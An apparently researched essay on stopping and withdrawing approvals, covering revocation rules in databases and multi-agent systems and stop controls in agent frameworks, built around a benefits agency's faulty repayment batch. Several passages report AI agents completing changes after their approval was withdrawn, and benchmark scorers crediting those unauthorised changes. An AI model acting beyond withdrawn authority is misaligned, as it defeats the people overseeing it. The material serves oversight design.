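South Africa's rule keeps an approval going during a dispute. Many people would argue for the reverse:

1. Someone who wrongly stops an action can usually let it go ahead later, so the mistake costs only a delay.
2. Someone who wrongly lets an action go ahead often cannot undo it.
3. Stopping should therefore need less evidence than starting, and less authority.

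Under one of the laws above, a deployer must suspend an AI system when its use "may" create a risk, before anyone has shown that it does. The GDPR requires only that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

The part about evidence can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, H the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, and D the harm of stopping a right one. Going ahead has an expected cost of p·H, and stopping has one of (1 − p)·D. Stopping is cheaper when

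> p > D / (D + H)

Suppose a wrong deduction costs a claimant 90 euros, including late fees on her rent, and holding a correct one for a month costs the agency 10 euros. Holding a deduction is then worthwhile if the probability that it is wrong exceeds 10%. In the repayment batch, 3.8% of the deductions are too high (38 of 1,000, of which 30 are too large and eight have no debt behind them at all), so holding the whole batch would cost more than it saved. Among the 140 deductions with changed records, 27% are too high, so holding those is clearly right. An inexpensive comparison of the data is more useful here than a low threshold for stopping everything.

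The argument depends on D being small, and often it isn't. Unlike holding a deduction, which lets a claimant keep her money, holding a benefit payment leaves her without it. If wrongly stopping a payment costs her 600 euros and wrongly making it costs the agency 300, stopping is worthwhile only when the probability that the payment is wrong exceeds 67%. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could end welfare payments, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting for the outcome. The problem is more acute with medical software. A program that controls a ventilator can't just stop, so a suspension has to include a fallback, such as the last safe setting under a nurse's supervision. It should be easy to return to the state that would do the least damage if returning to it were a mistake, and sometimes that means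 letting the payment or program continue.

D also grows with the length of the suspension. If a suspension costs 10 euros a day and a wrong action would cost 300, a three-day suspension is worthwhile when the probability that the action is wrong is above about 9%, but a 30-day suspension needs a probability above 50%. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short suspension for checking, but not one that lasts a month because nobody has done the check.

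Another objection is that people rely on approvals, but this carries legal weight mainly when an authority wants to undo an approval's past effects. A short suspension takes back nothing that people have already received. But a long one, such as three months, may leave a farmer who has hired workers because of an approved subsidy as badly off as a revocation would.

Making a system easy to stop also makes stopping it easy to abuse. An official could suspend a rival department's system indefinitely, and an attacker who knows what triggers an automatic stop could trigger it on purpose. Zhang and Xu model a version of this problem. If a platform can shut out users' AI agents whenever it likes, it can wait until users and developers have invested in them and then demand better terms. Users and developers foresee this and invest too little. Zhang and Xu propose letting the platform refuse only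 agents that fail verifiable requirements, such as revocability and auditability. Their simulations illustrate the model but do not measure a real dispute. Still, the remedy applies to suspensions in general, and whoever stops an action should have to give a reason that others can check.

The argument therefore applies to a short suspension of an action that can wait, but not to revocation or annulment, which nobody can simply lift. German law requires the same kind of formal act to end a decision as to make one, and a final withdrawal should probably require evidence and authority at least comparable to those behind the approval.

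### Suspension by a program

This suggests letting a monitoring program suspend an approval but allowing only a person to revoke it. Shajari's trading prototype partly works this way, since it cut the agent's authority only until the market returned to normal. The stop did little harm, because not placing an order today loses at most an opportunity. The owner had also set the policy in advance.

A program should not be able even to suspend EU farm subsidies by itself. *Digital Administration* (Hofmann, Mir and Schneider) describes a pilot project in which software examines satellite images of fields for breaches of the subsidy rules and only issues alerts. A person checks the images or visits the field before anyone refuses a subsidy or demands it back, and the farmer can point out errors first. If the software could hold payments by itself, a cloud obscuring a field in an image might leave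 a farm without income for weeks. Such a hold might also count as a solely automated decision with a significant effect on a person, which Article 22 of the GDPR allows only in limited cases.

So a temporary suspension can still do harm. A program should be able to suspend an approval on its own only if the action can wait, the suspension ends or is referred to a person within a fixed time, and the person affected doesn't lose money or care they need while it lasts. The South African checks would fail the last condition, since each wrong refusal costs someone a month's grant.

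The benefits agency's comparison program would pass this test. It could hold the 140 deductions on 20 March without anyone's approval, because no claimant is worse off if her deduction starts a few weeks late. Annulling the eight debts is a job for an official, who has to establish when each decision became wrong and whether the agency owes the claimant a refund.

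## Withdrawing authority that has been passed on

Suppose the print contractor has passed half of the benefits agency's 300 queued letters to a mailing house, which folds and posts them. The mailing house got its permission from the contractor and has never dealt with the agency. If the agency withdraws its approval, must the mailing house stop too? Does it matter that the contractor also prints for the tax office?

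The same problem arises when AI agents start sub-agents. Database engineers worked out a rule for passed-on permissions in the 1970s, and recent proposals for AI agents are easiest to understand by comparing them with that rule.

### The database rule

Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, set out the rule for withdrawing permissions in System R, an early IBM database. The user who creates a table can let others read or change it, and can allow them to pass those permissions on. Users can withdraw any permission they gave. Everyone's permissions must then be what they would have been if the withdrawn grant had never been made.

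Suppose A creates a table and gives B access, and B then gives C access. If A withdraws B's access, C loses access too, because B had none to pass on without A's grant. This is a cascading withdrawal, in which each lost permission ends the ones that depended on it.

The result is less obvious when B has two sources. Suppose A and D each have authority of their own, and B may pass on whatever it receives:

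| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | A authorises B |
| 20 | B authorises C |
| 30 | D authorises B |
| 40 | A withdraws its grant to B |

Applying the rule means crossing out the first line and replaying the others. At time 20, B has no permission yet, so C gets nothing. At time 30, B gets permission from D. B therefore keeps its permission after the withdrawal, but C loses its own. If D had authorised B at time 15, C would have kept its permission too.

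The database stores who made each grant and when, so it doesn't have to replay anything. After a withdrawal, it finds the earliest permission B still has, ends every grant B made before then, and repeats the procedure for everyone who lost a grant. It treats each kind of permission separately. In an example from Griffiths and Wade, a user passes on permission to read, insert and delete records, and one of her sources then withdraws its grant. The recipient loses only the permission to delete, because the user had received the other two from another source before she passed them on.

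The times also prevent two users from keeping each other's permissions in force. Suppose D isn't involved, and C authorises B in return at time 30. After A withdraws, B still has a permission on record from C. But C granted it after B had authorised C, so C's permission ends, and B's ends with it.

Ronald Fagin published a correction to this design in 1978. If B authorised C twice, the original database kept only the earlier time. Suppose that, in the table above, B authorises C again at time 35. B has D's permission by then, so C should keep its access when A withdraws. The original database ends C's access because it recorded only the grant at time 20. Fagin's version records both grants.

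Under either version, A can't predict whether C will lose access, because A can't see what else B holds. Griffiths and Wade therefore let A put a label on a grant. Whatever B passes on under that label ends when A withdraws the grant, even if B has the same permission from D, unless there is a grant with the same label from an independent source. An agency could label access to its letter file this way, and the mailing house would then lose that access when the agency withdrew the grant, regardless of the contractor's other clients.

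### How far a withdrawal should reach

Cascades can be disruptive when the reason for the withdrawal has nothing to do with the permissions further down. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, give the example of an employee who is promoted. She loses the permissions from her old job, and a cascade also removes the access of everyone she authorised, which somebody then has to grant again. They propose also offering withdrawal without a cascade.

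In *Revocations-A Classification* (2001), Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues sorted withdrawals along three dimensions. The definitions below follow Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, and the examples are invented.

| Dimension | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | A local withdrawal affects only the named person; a global one also affects everyone that person authorised | A supervisor changes jobs and her team keeps its access. Had she misused her access, the team might lose theirs too |
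| Dominance | A weak withdrawal leaves other people's grants to the same person alone; a strong one also ends grants by people who depend on the revoker | Head office ends a consultant's access. If the withdrawal is strong, the access that a branch office gave the consultant ends too |
| Resilience | After a deletion, someone else can grant the permission again; a negative authorisation is a ban that overrides such grants until someone lifts it | A manager bans an employee under investigation, so a colleague can't restore his access by mistake |

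These choices give eight kinds of withdrawal, but Cramer and Casini argue that the two that combine a ban with a weak withdrawal make no sense, because a ban overrides everyone's grants and a weak withdrawal is supposed to leave other people's grants alone.

They also found that the order of events can matter when it shouldn't. Suppose A has authorised both B and C. A is about to make a strong, global deletion of B's rights, while B is about to give C the same permission C already has from A. If A acts first, C is unaffected, but if B acts first, C loses all access, including the permission it had directly from A.

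Deletion also leaves nothing to restore. If an administrator wrongly deletes someone's access and then loses the power to delete access, the deletion still stands. Under the design by Bertino and colleagues, a ban blocks existing permissions but keeps them on file. Lifting the ban restores them, which makes a ban suitable for a suspension.

Whether withdrawing an outdated approval also withdraws the authority its recipient passed on should depend on whether the reason for the withdrawal applies to that authority too. If the official who signed on 1 March moves to another department, the mailing house can go on posting. But if a claimant's income was wrong, her letter is wrong too, so the withdrawal has to reach the mailing house.

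### Keeping access that another approval supports

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for AI agents that work for several organisations. They represent permissions as a graph in which each link runs from an agent or organisation to one it has authorised. An agent is authorised if at least one unbroken chain of links leads to it from a trusted source. When somebody withdraws link e from graph G, the agents that lose their authority are

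> reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where "reach" means every agent at the end of such a chain. An agent therefore loses its authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn link.

This rule gives a different result from the database rule for the earlier table. C keeps its permission after A withdraws because the chain from D to B to C is complete, and the order of the grants does not matter.

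There is a case for ending C's permission, because B had no authority from D at time 20 and D may never have heard of C. But B could authorise C again a moment later, so ending the permission might only cause an interruption. The older rule is probably better where D has to answer for how others use its authority, because it requires B to make a new decision about C. For a hundred short-lived sub-agents doing harmless work, repeating the grants may not be worth the effort.

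Both rules require a record of who authorised whom, and a list of current permissions is not enough. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two organisations whose lists are identical. In each, a manager agent has authorised another agent to export data, but the second organisation has also authorised that agent directly. If each organisation removes its manager agent, the export must stop in the first and may continue in the second.

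A full record of the grants takes up little space. In the model that Choi and colleagues use, it needs about 400 bits for 20 agents, compared with about 20 bits for a list of which agents hold a permission. But if the record wasn't kept, the list doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct it.

Asking an AI model to work out the answer from a summary isn't reliable either. Choi and colleagues gave four models short extracts from the event log for 16 pairs of cases with opposite correct answers. The models got both cases right in at most two pairs. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. This is weak evidence about their reasoning, because in a related test the two extracts in each pair were identical, so no reader could have told the cases apart. A program that has to determine whether a permission is still in force should query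 the full record.

Designers also have to decide whether the system deletes the links below a withdrawn one or stores them as inactive. Stored links work again as soon as the agent above them regains its authority, which is convenient after a short suspension but can be dangerous after a withdrawal. If the agency gave the contractor a new contract two years later, the mailing house could regain access that everyone had forgotten about.

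### The print contractor's other client

Under the rule by Liu and colleagues, a single surviving chain is enough, but they say the rule doesn't fit permissions that need two approvals at once. Zhu and Wang cover both cases by attaching "support sets" to each piece of work. A support set is a minimal group of approvals that together suffice for the work. Work that needs only one of two approvals has two sets with one approval in each, while work that needs both has one set containing both.

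Suppose the agency withdraws its whole approval on 21 March, when the contractor has four jobs. Here *a* stands for the agency's approval and *t* for the tax office's:

| Job | Support sets | After the agency withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Print and post 300 repayment letters | {a} | Must stop |
| Print 5,000 tax notices | {t} | Continues |
| Correct an address file that both offices use, started under the agency's approval | {a}, {t} | May continue once someone reassigns it to the tax office's approval |
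| Print a joint statement of tax and benefit debts | {a, t} | Must stop |

Zhu and Wang add a system that records which support set each job is using. The address file job is using the agency's. The tax office's approval would be enough, but the job doesn't switch to it automatically. To switch it, the system has to make a new authorisation decision, leave the remaining work and its permitted effects unchanged, and issue a single-use receipt. If the mailing house is doing part of the job, that part needs its own receipt or has to be included in the same reassignment.

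Without this step, work could continue under the wrong approval. For example, a contractor that still has a valid contract with the tax office might enter the repayment letters as tax office work so that it can finish them. The support-set rule prevents this because the tax office never approved letters about benefit debts.

Liu and colleagues' rule can also stop those letters, but only if the records are specific enough. In their tests, each link specifies the client, the resource, the action and any constraints. If the contractor's record contained only "may print letters", the link from the tax office would keep that permission valid and the 300 letters would go out.

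After reassignment, a job may have to wait for the new decision even when the outcome is obvious. The wait seems justified for the address file. Without it, the tax office would become responsible for work it may not know about, and if it later withdrew its own approval, the records would still link the job to the agency.

The replacement approval can also come from the authority that withdrew the old one. Zhu and Wang require only that the new approval be current, sufficient and independent of the withdrawn one. If the 140 changed incomes are spread evenly across the batch, 258 of the 300 letters concern people whose records haven't changed. The agency could approve those letters again based on version 8, and the contractor could reassign them to the new approval without reprinting them.

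### Ending too much and ending too little

A withdrawal can mistakenly stop valid work, such as the tax notices, or leave withdrawn authority in use, as when the 300 letters go out as tax office work. Liu and colleagues call these errors over-revocation and under-revocation. They measured both across 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single link, in small AI workflows that they built and ran.

| Method | Correct result | Typical error |
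|---|---|---|
| End the agent below the link and everything beneath it | 35.7% | In all 320 selected cases where a shared agent had another valid source, it lost its authority anyway |
| Do the same, but only inside one organisation's own system | 49.0% | In all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another organisation, it missed someone |
| End only what no other chain supports | 100% | None in this test |

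The last row had to be perfect because Liu and colleagues define a correct result by that rule. The other percentages come from 25 distinct combinations of workflow and input, and they depend on how the workflows were designed. The table therefore shows that the simpler methods fail on plausible arrangements of agents, but not how often they fail in practice.

The system that *xChk* (2026) describes uses the simplest method, in which deleting a parent agent also revokes all its descendants and their keys. This works well if every agent has only one parent. If an agent is shared, revoking it can stop work for a client who had no part in the withdrawal.

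Some under-revocation occurs even when each withdrawal looks correct by itself. Suppose the agency and the tax office both end the contractor's access to the address file on the same afternoon. Each office's program finds that the contractor still has access through the other office, so neither program removes it, and the contractor keeps access that neither office supports. In tests on randomly generated graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results in this way missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The solution is to remove all the withdrawn links first and then work out who still has a chain.

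Institutions will probably notice authority that was wrongly withdrawn much sooner than authority that was wrongly left in place. If the contractor wrongly stops the tax notices, the tax office will complain. If it wrongly sends the repayment letters, they look like any other letters, and a claimant who owes nothing may simply pay. Complaints will therefore push managers towards withdrawing too little authority. An agency can correct for this by checking, a few days after each withdrawal, whether anyone has used the withdrawn permission.

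### Permissions that work offline

All these rules assume that news of the withdrawal reaches whoever must act on it. Many systems issue permissions as signed files, or tokens, that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. The signature proves that the issuer gave the permission but not that it is still in force. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, also point out that a token's contents are fixed after it is issued, and that a chain of agents may need several nested tokens. They prefer to check each delegation when it is used, which requires a connection.

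UCAN, a specification for permissions that people and programs can pass on in this way, allows withdrawals to spread gradually through a network, so there may be no limit on how long delivery takes. If the resource exists in only one place, however, the issuer can send the withdrawal there and get confirmation within a known time. Similarly, if all the letters leave through one franking machine, the agency can contact the person who runs it instead of finding every subcontractor.

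Where no such place exists, issuers usually rely on short lifetimes. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for the actions that can still happen after a withdrawal:

> actions after withdrawal ≤ rate of actions × (lifetime + delivery time)

In a hypothetical system, each of 200 sub-agents performs two actions a minute, and news of a withdrawal takes five minutes to reach them.

| Lifetime of the permission | Actions per sub-agent after a withdrawal, at most | Renewals per day, all sub-agents | Sub-agents that lose permission if renewals fail for 20 minutes |
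|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | 57,600 | All |
| 1 hour | 130 | 4,800 | About a third |
| 24 hours | 2,890 | 200 | About 1% |

The last column assumes that expiry times are evenly spread and that sub-agents renew only at expiry. Short lifetimes reduce under-revocation, but they increase traffic and lead to a good deal of over-revocation during an outage. They also bring back automatic renewal, because no person will reconsider 57,600 permissions a day.

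Griffiths and Wade faced a similar trade-off. Users read tables constantly but rarely withdraw permissions, so most checks are unnecessary. System R therefore checked each user's permission for a table only once per transaction, so a withdrawal after that check had no effect until the transaction ended.

Another method makes a sub-agent's permission depend on regular check-ins from its parent agent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which each parent must periodically prove that it is still running. This limits how long its descendants can keep operating without it, provided that the clocks and keys work as the scheme assumes.

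If each agent checks only with the one directly above it, the delays can add up. With check-ins every ten minutes and four levels, the lowest agent might continue for 40 minutes after a withdrawal at the top. A missed check-in is ambiguous, because a broken connection looks the same as a withdrawal. Each parent agent also has to stay running, even if its only remaining task is to answer its sub-agents.

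*Revocation*, part of a 1998 USENIX paper on secure delegation, describes a scheme in which users can make a delegation irrevocable if performance matters more to them than being able to withdraw it. That may be reasonable for a permission that lasts a few seconds, but not for a print order that is valid for a month.

A daily check would be enough for the mailing house. Just before the last collection, it could ask the contractor whether the agency's order still stands, and hold the letters if it gets no answer, since a day's delay does little harm. Checking when it accepts the letters would be too early.

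## Stopping actions that are already under way

Marking an approval as withdrawn in the agency's own records does not by itself stop actions already under way. If an official withdraws the approval of 1 March this way, the print contractor still has 300 letters and the payments service still has 1,000 instructions, and neither checks the agency's records before acting. Similarly, work that an AI agent has queued can go ahead after the user stops the agent.

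### What a stop signal proves

Suppose an agent arranging a conference has reserved a hotel hall, queued a message to confirm the reservation, and asked a travel company's program to book flights. The user then withdraws her approval and gets several reassuring signals. The table applies a comparison by Zhu and Wang to this case.

| Signal | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
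| Cancellation acknowledged | The travel company's system accepted the request or tried to carry it out | The program has already passed the booking to an airline |
| Process ended | The agent's program has stopped on one machine | The queued message confirms the hall |
| Credential revoked | The issuer no longer accepts that credential | The hotel confirms the hall without checking the credential again |
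| One provider reports no open work | The hotel has nothing left to do for the agent | The airline issues the tickets |

Two common protocols for agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), treat cancellation as a request. This is sensible because a remote system can't guarantee that it will stop work that has passed its commit point. A reply to the request therefore doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

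OAuth's revocation standard, RFC 7009, lets a program ask the issuer to invalidate a particular access or refresh token. This works well wherever someone checks the token again before acting. It doesn't help if a hotel checked the token only when it took the reservation, or if an agent used the token to obtain a second credential.

Combining the signals doesn't solve the problem. In Zhu and Wang's main example, the first three signals are all genuine, but a remote worker still turns a reservation into a purchase because its queue had already accepted the message.

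Work can still be under way even when every provider correctly reports "no open work". Suppose the print contractor has loaded 150 letters into a van, and the mailing house has not yet received them. The contractor reports that it has no letters left and the mailing house reports that it has received none, but the 150 letters in the van can still go out.

### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a toolkit that comes with its own approval prompts, cancel functions and time limits. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. The names and documentation of such controls imply four promises:

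- While the agent waits for a person's decision, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- When the agent resumes, no action takes effect twice.
- After the user sees that a run was cancelled or timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

No vendor guarantees all of this in writing. Khan therefore describes a mismatch between what operators expect and what the controls do, and leaves open whether each case is a bug or a design choice. The test programs used no AI model, so the results depend only on the framework.

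| Framework | Another action ran during the approval pause | An action ran twice after resuming | An action took effect after cancellation | An action took effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
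| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CrewAI | No approval before execution | – | Yes, from a separate thread | No, but the error came only after the action had finished |

All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action failed in the first column. Suppose an agent decides in one step to refund a customer and to email her that the refund is on its way. The refund needs approval, so the framework pauses it. The email is a separate branch of the same step, and it goes out before the manager decides. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it.

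Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out when actions take effect while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions that could run in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch. A developer who uses LangGraph can therefore avoid the fault by keeping consequential actions out of any step that contains an approval request, though this makes the agent slower.

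The frameworks differ in the other columns, so these faults are avoidable. For example, LlamaIndex Workflows records completed steps and doesn't repeat them. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least warns the developer that the limit wouldn't work.

Khan tested whether real models trigger the first fault by running GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a DeepSeek model and Llama 3.3 on three tasks, with 300 runs per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a consequential action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama for 56, Claude for 26 and DeepSeek for none. The action took effect during the pause every time a model output several action requests at once in the relevant pattern.

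That last result is less striking than it looks, because Khan's test program always placed the consequential action on a branch beside the approval request, and the earlier tests had already shown how LangGraph handles such a branch. The uncertain part was how often models would request several actions together, and Khan had chosen the three tasks because they encourage such requests.

On ordinary tasks, models seldom request an action that needs approval together with other actions in the same turn. Khan examined 431 turns in which two models used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In 71 turns they requested an action that would need approval, and they never combined it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52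 such turns, and Claude never did.

Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend more on the task than on the model's caution. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as merging code and announcing it, the model requested both steps at once in all 500 runs. These jobs were also hand-picked, but 45 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench need at least two consequential changes. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models also submitted two changes together in Santos-Grueiro's ticket tests.

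User reports provide less evidence. Khan found 13 public reports of failed stop controls. Five concern approvals in parallel branches, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding. Perhaps this rarely happens, or perhaps people who reject an action don't check whether another one took effect.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, outside the framework, that every action must pass through. It holds each consequential action until the person decides. In the same 1,200 runs, it let none through during the pause and added a delay of about a millisecond per change. The remedy depends on developers connecting every tool to the program, since a tool they forget can act without going through it.

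### Whether agents stop by themselves

An agent that noticed its approval had ended could stop without help from the framework. Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents do this, using five models and 18 tasks, such as changing a record in a ticket system. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. While the agent was working, the owner of the data either withdrew the approval or changed one of the other conditions.

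Each model faced 36 such changes in each of three versions of the test. In one, it received no signal. In another, it received a factual notice with the result of its preparation. In the third, it could check a status tool at any time. The table shows the number of runs in which the model completed the task without valid authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
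|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused the remaining requests.)

The first column partly reflects the design of the test. An agent without a signal could not learn that someone had withdrawn an approval, so completing the task in those runs was unauthorised by definition, and we can't infer anything from it about the model's judgement. But agents could see 14 of the 36 changes with the ordinary tools for reading data. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in eight of those 14 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in nine.

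For most models, a notice worked far better than a status tool, because an agent has to choose to use the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always used it, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in a third of the runs and continued the action in most of the others. An institution that withdraws an approval should therefore notify the agent directly instead of publishing the withdrawal and relying on the agent to check.

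Notices can also arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it had sent the final change together with the preparation, before the notice could reach it. The tasks were synthetic and each ran only once per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

A second experiment covered a whole programming job, in which agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it. The owner revoked permission to publish after the agent had read that permission. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models ran the job four times each. When the publishing service checked only that nobody else had changed the code, all 12 publications went through despite the revocation, and all of that code passed its tests. When the service also checked the permission, it refused all 12. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a test site for which it had a separate permission, as its instructions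 advised, and in the other it stopped. None of the agents had asked about its permission before the first attempt, so they learned of the revocation from the refusal.

Standard measures of success may not show that an agent acted after its approval was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro took three τ-bench tasks and revoked the approval just before the agent made its first change. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models made the unauthorised change in all 12 runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave every run full credit because it compares the final database with the expected one, which still reflected the customer's original request. A company that chooses an agent by such scores could easily pick one that ignores withdrawals, unless it also counts how many of the successes were authorised.

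### Making a withdrawal effective

Even a careful agent can check an approval too early. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a program checked both the approval service and the ticket service before making a change. This caught approvals that had already ended, but when the approval ended after the check, the change went through in all 15 runs.

Zhu and Wang therefore build their procedure for stopping around a fence, a check that happens at the commit point in the same step as the action:

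1. **End the old authority at one recorded moment.** The approver's system gives each period of authority a number. To withdraw, it marks the current number as ended in a permanent record. In the same step, it fixes the list of places where actions can take effect and the list of work that is on its way between them. Repeating the order doesn't create a second cut-off.
2. **Issue nothing new under the old number.** From that moment, nobody can use the old authority to start a job, create a credential or authorise another agent. A later approval needs a decision of its own.
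3. **Place a fence at every commit point.** Each mail server, payment system or database that could carry out an action starts to refuse anything that rests on the old number.
4. **Account for work in transit.** For each item that left one place before the cut-off, someone must establish whether the next place accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. **Report one of three results**: "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

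A cut-off is quick because it needs only one record, but fences take time to reach everyone. Suppose the agency records the cut-off at 10:00 and the contractor puts up its fence at 10:40. A letter that the contractor posts at 10:25 still goes out. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the final result can still be "stopped", provided that the contractor gives a receipt showing that the letter went out before the fence was up. "Stopped" means that nothing more can happen under the old authority. Actions may still have happened after the cut-off, and an official who assumes that none did will overlook the 10:25 letter.

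The receipt has to come from the contractor's own log, which shows directly whether the letter or the fence came first. The agency's clock and the contractor's clock may disagree by a few minutes, so comparing times from both could get that order wrong.

For work in transit, the lists must agree item by item:

> items sent before the cut-off = items on the fixed list = items accepted, refused or expired

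Counting the letters isn't enough to show that all of them have been stopped. If the contractor lost one of 300 letters and printed another twice, it would still count 300, and the lost letter might be in a postbag.

The three results also have an order of priority. If anyone knows of an action that can still go ahead, the result is "not stopped", even if other information is missing. If nobody knows of one but some evidence is missing or contradictory, the result is "cannot tell". The result is "stopped" only when the evidence is complete, and waiting longer never changes either of the other results to "stopped".

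With some systems, the approver's answer will always be "cannot tell". If a provider offers no fence, no expiry date and no reliable way to look up its pending work, its replies may be the same whether or not an action is still waiting, so analysing them more carefully can't help. Zhou and Zhang point out that guessing is dangerous, because a program that retries an action with an unknown outcome may carry it out twice.

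Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases. In the main ones, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the controller did | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | It went through in both cases |
| Also recorded a cut-off, but placed no fence | It went through |
| Also recorded a cut-off and placed a fence | The fence refused it in both cases |
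| Did the same, then restarted the system | The fence refused it |
| Did the same, while another program used an outdated copy of the records | The fence refused it |

The worker did the same thing every time, so the comparison shows that the fence stopped the action and the cut-off alone did not. All 17 cases came out as planned, and the two with missing evidence stayed at "cannot tell". A separately written checking program agreed with every result. It also rejected 44 records that had been falsified and then made to look consistent.

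These tests show that the software does what its design requires, but they ran locally without a real mail, payment or cloud provider, and the "actions" were harmless log entries. The mathematical proof that "stopped" is never a false result also assumes that the list of commit points is complete and that every commit point enforces its fence. An organisation can probably meet both conditions inside its own systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) observes that an organisation can no longer control the whole environment by itself once its agents share it with other organisations. The benefits agency can't put a fence inside the payments service unless the service agrees, so it should settle that in the contract well before it needs to stop anything.

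A suspension can use the same fences. The agency then leaves the authority in place and removes the fences when it lifts the suspension.

### Permissions that end by themselves

Short-lived permissions can also limit late actions when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a permission for one exact action, with an expiry time and a single-use number. The other service uses up the permission in the same step that makes the change.

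The danger is that someone withdraws the approval just after the service has issued such a permission. The permission can then still work until it expires, and slightly longer if the clocks disagree. Let t be the lifetime and e the largest error of either clock. In the worst case, the issuer's clock is fast by e and the recipient's clock is slow by e:

- At the moment of issue, the issuer's clock shows e, so the permission carries the expiry time e + t.
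- The recipient accepts it until its own clock shows e + t.
- Because that clock is slow by e, the true time is then e + t + e.

The recipient can therefore accept the action at most

> t + 2e

after issue. With a lifetime of 5 minutes and clock errors of up to 2 seconds, this is 300 + 4 = 304 seconds. If the approval service stops issuing permissions and waits 304 seconds, it knows that no permission from before the stop can still start an action, even if the other service never answers. An action that began just in time may still finish a moment later.

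The bound is measured from the time the permission is issued. If the approver withdraws four minutes after the last permission was issued, that permission can last at most another 64 seconds. Clock errors can also shorten a permission's lifetime. If the issuer's clock is slow and the recipient's is fast, the permission can end after 296 seconds, and an action that arrives in the last few seconds of the intended lifetime fails even though nobody has withdrawn the approval.

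A permission's lifetime can also be too short for legitimate work. Santos-Grueiro had sixteen programs on a desktop computer make separate changes at the same time. Almost none of the changes finished before their permissions expired when the lifetime was 100 milliseconds, but about 99% finished when it was one second, and all did when it was ten. With a faster setup on a cloud server, about 95% finished even with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds. A sensible lifetime is therefore somewhat longer than the slowest normal action takes, and organisations have to measure how long that is.

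The repayment instructions wait 27 days between approval and their inclusion in the payment file, so a five-minute permission could not cover the wait. The payments service would have to request a permission for each deduction on 28 March, just before it locks the file. This would suit the agency well, because the agency could refuse any deduction until the last few minutes.

### What the agency can still stop

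On 20 March the agency can hold the actions it has not yet passed on and recall those a contractor has not yet carried out. It can only correct the actions that have already happened.

| Item | What is still possible | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unissued letters | Hold | An instruction to the agency's own post room |
| 300 queued letters | Recall | The contractor and the mailing house must stop before posting and account for each letter |
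| 1,000 deduction instructions | Recall until 28 March | The payments service must leave them out of its file |
| 600 sent letters | Only correct | A new letter to each person whose sum was wrong |

According to the recalculation, the sum is wrong for 50 of the 1,000 claimants. If these are spread evenly, 30 have already received a wrong letter, 15 have one in the contractor's queue and 5 have one still at the agency. On 20 March nobody knows yet which claimants are affected, so the agency has to stop all 400 remaining letters to catch the 20 wrong ones. Holding them for a few days is reasonable, as long as they still arrive early enough before a deduction.

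The 300 queued letters are the hardest to account for. Suppose the contractor has 150 of them and reports that it has passed the other 150 to the mailing house, which has counted its stock and found 148. The two missing letters are known to be on their way somewhere, so the result is "not stopped" and the agency has to look for them. If the mailing house had not replied, the result would be "cannot tell" and the agency would have to reach the mailing house.

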